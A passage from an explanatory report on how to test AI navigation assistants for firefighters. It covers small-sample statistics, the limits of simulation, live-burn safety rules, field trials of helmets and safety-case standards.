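A developer who plans to publish such a margin should use a method that is valid for small samples. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) illustrates the danger with a robot that has a true success rate of 55% but, by chance, succeeds in only one of eight trials. The standard t-test interval for that result has an upper limit of about 42%, well below the true rate.

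### When trials cannot be paired

Chen and Weng also point out that matched pairs may be impossible when a real trial can't be reliably reproduced in simulation. A slight draught or a different fold in a blanket could change which way the flames spread. One remedy is to average several simulated attempts for each real one, as Badithela and colleagues did with 20 attempts from slightly different starting positions. For each real fire, a tester could run 20 simulated fires with small differences in ignition and draught, and use the share of successful trips as the simulated score.

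Chen and Weng's own remedy needs no pairs. For every possible success rate μ, imagine a gambler who bets that μ is wrong. After each real trial, the gambler's money changes by the factor

1 + λ(y − μ)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the stake, chosen before the trial. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. Testers can therefore rule out any rate against which it does. For example, someone betting against a success rate of 90% with λ = −3 multiplies the money by 3.7 after a failure and by 0.7 after a success. Three failures in a row multiply it by about 51, which rules out 90%.

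The simulators only help to set the size of each bet. Before each trial, the software combines the predictions of many simulators and gives more weight to those that have fitted the real results so far. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid. Testers can also check the interval after every burn and stop when it is narrow enough, which would invalidate an ordinary 95% interval.

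With 30 or fewer real trials, Chen and Weng's intervals were about 32% narrower on average than those from the methods they compared, and about 10% narrower with ten or fewer. Some of those tests used recorded robot results that had no matching simulator, so the researchers substituted artificial probability distributions. The improvement in those tests came from better betting, so it is not evidence that simulating the robot helped.

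*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a similar approach but produces a single estimate without a guaranteed interval. *X4Val* (2026), a related method, replaces the matched simulated run with a learned prediction, but according to Chen and Weng its guarantee holds only for large samples.

### Trials without a failure

If an assistant completes all n trials safely, its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

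| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time at two live burns a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15 days |
| 300 | 1% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Over 4 years |

Fire researchers have run 37 burns in one project and 40 in another, so 30 is a realistic number for a well-funded team. Even if the assistant had no failures in 30 burns, it could still endanger its user on one trip in ten. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 with one failure.

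The same rule applies to paired trials. If 30 pairs all agree, the simulator could still be wrong about one trip in ten.

Three hundred trials in fog are affordable. If all of them succeed, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only in fog. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so ten trips through one burning house are much weaker evidence than one trip through each of ten burning houses.

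### Choosing buildings and fires

Repeated trials in the same building tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of trials per building and c is the correlation between trials in the same building. Suppose the 30 trials took place in three buildings, ten in each, and c is 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the 30 trials provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the 18-point margin of error grows to about 30 points. Running extra trials in new buildings would reduce that margin more than running them in the same three.

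Testers should list the buildings and fires their claim covers, then choose the physical trials from that list at random. Xu and colleagues' protocol works this way. The test organisers select the paired trials, so a developer cannot pick the easy ones.

Rare but dangerous fires may need more than their share of trials. Suppose a department's records show that 80% of the relevant fires start in kitchens and 20% in bedrooms, but testers burn equal numbers of each. If the assistant succeeds in 90% of the kitchen fires and 40% of the bedroom fires, the plain average is 65%. Weighting the results by the department's records gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. The report should also include the bedroom result, because a firefighter in a bedroom fire has only a 40% chance of success.

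Some buildings will be unavailable for physical trials. The Massachusetts Firefighting Academy forbids its instructors to hold live burns in "acquired structures", such as condemned houses, and allows only buildings and props made for repeated burning. A test programme under that policy could not include an old timber house with hidden gaps in its walls. Prediction-powered inference cannot make up for the missing trials, because a correction measured in purpose-built structures may be wrong for the old house.

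### Safety rules for live burns

Most American and Canadian rules build on NFPA 1403, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for live-fire training. According to IAFC's *NFPA 1400* (2025), the 2026 edition combines NFPA 1403 with six other training standards. The Texas rule, *37 Tex. Admin. Code § 427.218*, bans anyone from playing a victim inside the building and allows at most five students per instructor. Everyone taking part must first attend a briefing and walk through the building. Government of Ontario's *7-8 Live fire training* recommends a similar walk-through and a written safety plan.

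Limiting fuel is not enough to protect participants. Regan's report warns that people can be burned even when a fire is too small to flash over, and advises instructors to consider time, distance and shielding. In a trial of an assistant, an instructor with a separate view of the conditions should be able to overrule it immediately, and a hose crew should be ready before anyone enters.

These rules make sense, but they remove some of the conditions a navigation assistant is meant to handle. A mannequin can replace the victim. The walk-through is a bigger problem, because a firefighter who knows the way out can ignore bad advice and may succeed without good advice. Robots avoid this problem because they can enter a live burn with no map and nobody inside. For an assistant, testers can use people who don't know the building in clear air and fog, and briefed firefighters in live burns. None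 of these trials tests whether the assistant can guide someone who doesn't know the building through a real fire.

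## What simulation alone can support in a safety claim for firefighters

A developer who offers a navigation assistant to a fire department will probably have data from thousands of simulated trips, some trials in fog and very few live burns. Whether the developer can fairly make a particular safety claim depends on how much it relies on assumptions about real fires and real people.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

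| Claim | What has to be true | Can simulation alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy avoids the hazards in the code | The simulator applies its own rules correctly, and the test runs cover the stated buildings and fires | Yes |
| The policy beats a named alternative in the simulator | Both methods get the same information and the same chances to change course | Yes |
| The policy withstands the variation in the simulator | The developer states the ranges, reports the worst cases as well as the average, and doesn't retrain the policy for the hardest ones | Yes, within those ranges |
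| The policy is safe enough to advise a crew | The simulated fire, sensors and score are close enough to reality, firefighters can follow the advice in time, and they are safer with it than without it | No |

Even the weakest claim can be false if the simulator scores contact with fire incorrectly. Suppose the invisible region that counts as fire is 20 centimetres narrower than the flame on the screen. The agent could walk through the edge of the flame and still get a perfect score. More simulated runs would not reveal the error, because the same faulty rule scores every run. Somebody has to inspect the code, or put an agent in the edge of the flame and check that the simulator records a burn.

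Showing that one method outperforms another requires a fair comparison, which neither the 2020 game-engine agent nor SafeStep had. Developers can fix this in simulation alone by giving both methods the same observations and letting both replan.

Training on widely varied simulated fires helps only if the variation covers the ways the simulator gets real fires wrong. The first version of P-Flash, a model that predicts flashover, trained on thousands of varied simulated fires but still failed in real bedrooms because the simulated mattresses burned too slowly.

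The claim that a policy is safe enough to advise a crew faces all these problems and new ones. Suppose a fire chief is 90% sure of each of five premises: the simulated fire is accurate enough, the simulated sensors are accurate enough, the score counts real harm, firefighters can follow the advice in time, and they are safer with it than without it. If the doubts are independent, the chief should be only 0.9⁵, or 59%, sure that all five are true, and another million simulated trips would not raise that figure.

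Developers can easily forget to compare crews using the assistant with crews working without one. An assistant that fails on 3% of trips is an improvement if crews currently get lost on 5%, but a danger if they get lost on 1%.

### Testing the 2020 abstract

In their 2020 abstract, Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón call their method a promising foundation for an assistant "capable of safely guiding fire fighters through live fire environments". Their experiment tested something different for nearly every word of that phrase:

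| Words in the abstract | What the experiment tested |
|---|---|
| "capable" | Reaching the target on more than 80% of attempts |
| "safely" | Avoiding contact with simulated fire |
| "guiding" | An agent that moved itself and advised nobody |
| "fire fighters" | No firefighters (people steered some example runs for training, but nobody followed the agent's directions) |
| "live fire environments" | Flames and smoke in Unreal Engine |

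An 80% success rate would also be low for a guide. If the trip in and the trip out each have an independent 80% chance of success, a firefighter completes both only 64% of the time.

Read literally, the researchers' abstract claims only a foundation, which can be promising even if nothing built on it is safe yet. But in the body of the paper, they write that a system could use the agent's knowledge to interpret a real scene and give firefighters step-by-step directions. That would require the simulated fire to match real fire in whatever affects the choice of route, and they report no evidence that it does.

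They also concede that "incidents in the fire ground are hardly predictable by a machine learning system", and argue that machine learning is better at judging current conditions quickly. The distinction is sensible, but route advice always involves some prediction. A firefighter who crawls three metres in ten seconds needs about 17 seconds to cross a five-metre room, so advice to cross it is safe only if the room stays passable for that long.

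The evidence supports the claim that, in a virtual building, the agent usually reached its target without touching simulated fire, and did so far more often than planners that could not change course. That is a reasonable result for a proof of concept, but it gives a fire chief almost no information about whether to use the system.

### From moving a robot to advising a person

Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón describe their agent as immune to disorientation from stress, but the firefighter who has to follow its directions can still become disoriented. Even if the policy chooses correctly, its advice can be miscommunicated or misunderstood.

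At the same crawling speed, a firefighter moves 90 centimetres during a three-second delay, which is more than the width of an 80-centimetre doorway. An instruction to turn left that was correct when the software issued it could therefore lead the firefighter into a wall. "Left" is also ambiguous if the camera is on the helmet and the firefighter has turned to look at something. An instruction such as "take the next door on the wall you are touching" would avoid both problems, but the assistant would need to recognise doors and walls reliably in smoke.

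Firefighters may also come to rely on the assistant too much. Suppose crews without one get lost on 2% of trips, and crews with one stop keeping track of their route. If the assistant fails on 5% of trips and half of those failures leave the crew lost, crews with the assistant would get lost more often, on 2.5% of trips.

Telling firefighters to question the advice doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose 5% of instructions are wrong, and a firefighter catches half of those but also rejects 4% of the correct ones and goes the wrong way whenever they do. The error rate is then 2.5% + 0.95 × 4%, or about 6.3%, compared with 5% for obeying every instruction. A simulator can model this behavior, but the percentages have to come from experiments with firefighters.

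An assistant can also conflict with the way crews search. Firefighters commonly keep a hand on the wall or stay with a hose line so that they can find their way back by touch. A policy whose rewards favour short routes may learn to send them across the middle of a room, where they would have no wall or hose to follow if the assistant failed.

The assistant's routes can also conflict with the incident commander's orders. In the 2021 thesis, Bhattarai notes that incident commanders make the final decisions at a fire, and that firefighters have to rely on their own judgement when communication breaks down. A commander might order one crew to open an upstairs window just as the assistant sends another up the stairs, which could draw hot gas over the crew on the stairs. The assistant therefore needs to show the commander its routes, and everyone needs to know beforehand that the commander's orders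 take priority.

Bhattarai analysed past fire responses and found that communication problems were among the problems most often associated with failed operations. An assistant that needs a radio link to a computer outside would therefore depend on one of the least reliable parts of the operation. Running the policy on the firefighter's own equipment would let the assistant work without the link, but the commander would still need it to see the route.

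### The helmets that fire departments are trying

Several US fire departments are trying C-THRU, a helmet-mounted display made by Qwake Technologies. It combines thermal imaging with computer vision and AI to help firefighters see and navigate in smoke, according to Turlock Journal's *Turlock showcases use of new thermal imaging firefighter helmet system* (2026). Nothing in the public descriptions cited here suggests that it chooses routes with a policy trained by trial and error. It seems mainly to help firefighters see, leaving the choice of route to them.

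Axios' *Carmel firefighters test augmented reality helmets* (2026) reports that Qwake developed the helmets over more than a decade under a $10 million contract from the US Department of Homeland Security, and that ten cities were testing them. A reporter who tried one at a demonstration called the amount of information in the eyepiece "staggering". This is only one person's impression outside a fire, but it is a reason to test how much information firefighters can take in while crawling through smoke.

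In September 2026, Waco, Texas, agreed to a three-year trial costing $396,000, according to FireRescue1's *Texas FD to evaluate new thermal imaging helmet system* (2026). Firehouse's *Waco, TX, Firefighters to Review Hands-Free, High-Tech Thermal Imaging System* (2026) adds that 16 devices will enter service in 2027, after Qwake's designers train the firefighters. The cost is about $25,000 per device, including software. A larger field study involves 80 departments, and Daily Dispatch's *Florida Fire Rescue Tests Cutting-Edge C-THRU Helmet System in National Field Study* says it covers training and real emergencies.

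The Department of Homeland Security assessed Qwake Technologies' C-THRU device in the field and released the results in May 2024, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *DHS S&T Release Field Assessment Report on C-THRU* (2024). *DHS assesses Qwake Technologies' C-THRU device at San Diego Fire-Rescue Training Center*, a summary in Fire and Safety Journal Americas, reports that the helmet improved navigation but that the assessors found problems with its balance and with connectivity in rural areas. They used simulated smoke and planned to evaluate durability in extreme conditions later.

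This is useful evidence about poor visibility. It supports part of the claim in the City of Corpus Christi's *Corpus Christi Fire Department Welcomes Next Generation Firefighting Technology* that the helmet helps crews "navigate, communicate, and operate in zero-visibility environments". But simulated smoke doesn't test how the camera performs in hot gas. Independent testing is another concern. Andy Starnes of Insight Training told the journal that his organisation had not had a chance to evaluate the device and could only discuss what others had published.

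Firehouse's *Qwake, webAI Partnership Provides Predictive Intelligence to the Fireground* (2026) describes an agreement under which Qwake would go beyond showing firefighters their surroundings and add predictive AI for incident commanders. Before commanders rely on any predictions of how a fire will develop, those predictions should undergo the kind of test that showed P-Flash had missed bedroom flashovers.

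### When a simulation counts as evidence

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains a method for deciding how much scrutiny a simulation needs, based on how serious a wrong decision could be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. The most serious category includes death and permanent disability, so it would cover sending a firefighter the wrong way. In that category, the ratings are:

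| Influence of the simulation | Typical evidence besides the simulation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling | None | Red |
| Significant | Ample tests of similar systems in similar conditions | Red |
| Moderate | The same, plus limited tests of the real system in real conditions | Red |
| Minor | Some tests of the real system in real conditions | Yellow |
| Negligible | Ample tests of the real system in real conditions | Yellow |

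The simulation can still be used under a red rating, but it should meet all of the standard's requirements. Under a yellow rating, managers and technical authorities decide whether it should. Testing the real assistant in real conditions would have to include live burns with people following its advice. NASA wrote the standard for its own projects and doesn't define an acceptable level of safety, so a fire department could use it only as a guide.

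The standard also grades how well a model agrees with measurements, from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 (agreement on every output across the full range of real operating conditions). Level 1 requires a conceptual model that sufficiently addresses the problem. The 2020 game-engine fire would probably score 0 as a model for guiding firefighters, since the researchers report no heat flux or gas concentrations. Level 2 requires agreement with a representative system on at least some important outputs. The fire solver behind Fire as a Service might reach level 2 for temperature, because it was compared with a gas-burner experiment, but not for the radiant heat that the route planner used.

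NASA grades a model's input data separately. This would help in a case like P-Flash, where the weak part was the furniture data, not the fire simulator. NASA also advises against combining the grades, so a good grade in one area cannot make up for a poor one in another.

In a handbook for applying the standard, NASA (2026) warns that AI models bring additional risks and that what a model leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. It tells analysts to report violated assumptions and limits along with their results. For a fire simulator, they might report that in the simulation doors never move, smoke contains no carbon monoxide, and the firefighter obeys instantly.

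Vehicle regulators are making similar checks compulsory. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk, and must keep monitoring them in service. They must do this through a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

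GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for these rules, which combined virtual, track and real-world testing. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools must also meet strict credibility criteria. The rules don't apply to firefighting, but their structure would suit it well, with training buildings in place of test tracks. Real-world testing would be much harder to match, because a car can be tested on ordinary journeys every day, but a fire crew may rarely need help finding its way out.

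The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they dispatch firefighters or set priorities among emergency calls. It doesn't specifically list systems that advise a firefighter inside a building. Such a system could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of protective equipment that an outside body has to assess. The developer would then have to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much.

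### What simulation does well

Simulation is better at rejecting policies than at approving them. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies, of which 20 are good enough for physical trials, and the simulator passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones:

| | Good policies | Bad policies | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 19 | 32 | 37% |
| Fail in simulation | 1 | 48 | 2% |

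Failing in simulation is strong evidence here that a policy won't work, but passing is only weak evidence that it will. Screening in the simulator has cut the number of policies that need physical trials by about half and rejected only one good policy. It would help less if the simulator often failed good policies, for example because of flawed scans like those in Gervet and colleagues' tests. Developers should therefore find out why a policy failed before they discard it.

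Simulation can also expose software faults that have little to do with fire. On thousands of simulated trips, a tester can cut the radio link for a minute, freeze the thermal image or feed in a false position, and check whether the assistant keeps giving out-of-date directions. If it does, the tester has found a real fault, even if the simulated fire is crude.

Finally, simulation can help testers choose which fires to light. NASA's standard recommends identifying inputs for which a small change greatly affects the result. If opening a door ten seconds earlier turns a safe route into a deadly one, testing that case is a good use of one of the few available live burns. So is testing a case for which two fire simulators give conflicting results. Because testers choose these burns for their difficulty, they should keep them separate when estimating a success rate.

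### A safety argument for finding the way back

In the thesis, Bhattarai proposes a virtual guide to lead disoriented firefighters back to safety. A limited version would record a firefighter's route into a building and, on request, give directions back along that route only. This removes the need to prove that a policy can choose well among rooms it has never seen. Learned software would only have to work out where the firefighter is and whether the route is still open.

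Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón (2020) already suggested part of the design, which is to store distance measurements along a path and compare them with later ones, so that a large change reveals a new obstacle. This could detect a fallen bookcase but not hot gas in an otherwise clear hallway, so the device would also need heat sensors.

The developer might claim that, in single-storey houses and within ten minutes of entry, fewer than 1.5% of trips involve a dangerous direction from the device that no one notices. Crews would still use hose lines as they do now, and the device would be a backup for anyone who loses contact with the hose. If the device could not determine its position or whether the route was open, it would give a warning and stop giving directions.

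The argument then has to cover each way the device could fail. The percentages here are assumptions:

| Problem | Share of trips | Share of these problems that the device or crew catches | Trips with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device loses its position | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Fire or debris blocks the route | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| The firefighter mishears a direction | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
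| Total | | | 1.3% |

Xiao and colleagues' radar-guided robot suggests that a device could track its position in smoke. Unlike that robot, however, a firefighter would often have to record the route while crawling through smoke. Trials in fog could measure how often the device loses its position. Trials with volunteers wearing blacked-out masks and hearing recorded fire noise could measure how often people mishear directions.

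Blocked routes are the hardest part to test without a real fire. If hot gas fills a hallway and blinds the thermal camera, the device may fail to detect that the route is blocked. If the share of blocked routes it detects fell from 95% to 50%, unnoticed errors from this cause would rise from 0.5% to 5% of trips, and unnoticed errors from all causes would total 5.8%. A simulator would reveal this problem only if the simulated hot gas affected the simulated thermal camera.

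Testing each safeguard separately reduces the number of live burns. If the device caught 60 blocked routes out of 60, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them. The other two safeguards would need 30 and 15 trials without a miss, none of which would require a fire. Testing complete trips instead would take 200 trips without an unnoticed error to support the 1.5% claim.

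Despite the saving, the three results together give only about 85% confidence, and the developer still has to estimate how often each problem occurs. The device would also have to be considerably better than claimed to be likely to pass. Even a device that caught 99% of blocked routes would have only a 55% chance of catching 60 in a row.

The developer also needs a comparison with firefighters who don't have the device. Volunteers could retrace routes with and without it, in random order, after losing contact with the hose line. If almost all of them find the way out without it, the device isn't worth the added risk of being sent the wrong way.

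If the results supported the claim, a department could begin a monitored trial and record every use. At an error rate of 1.3%, five or more errors in the first 100 uses would happen only about 1% of the time, so five errors would be a good reason to withdraw the claim. If a wrong direction from the device injured anyone, the department should stop using it immediately, even if there had been fewer than five errors.
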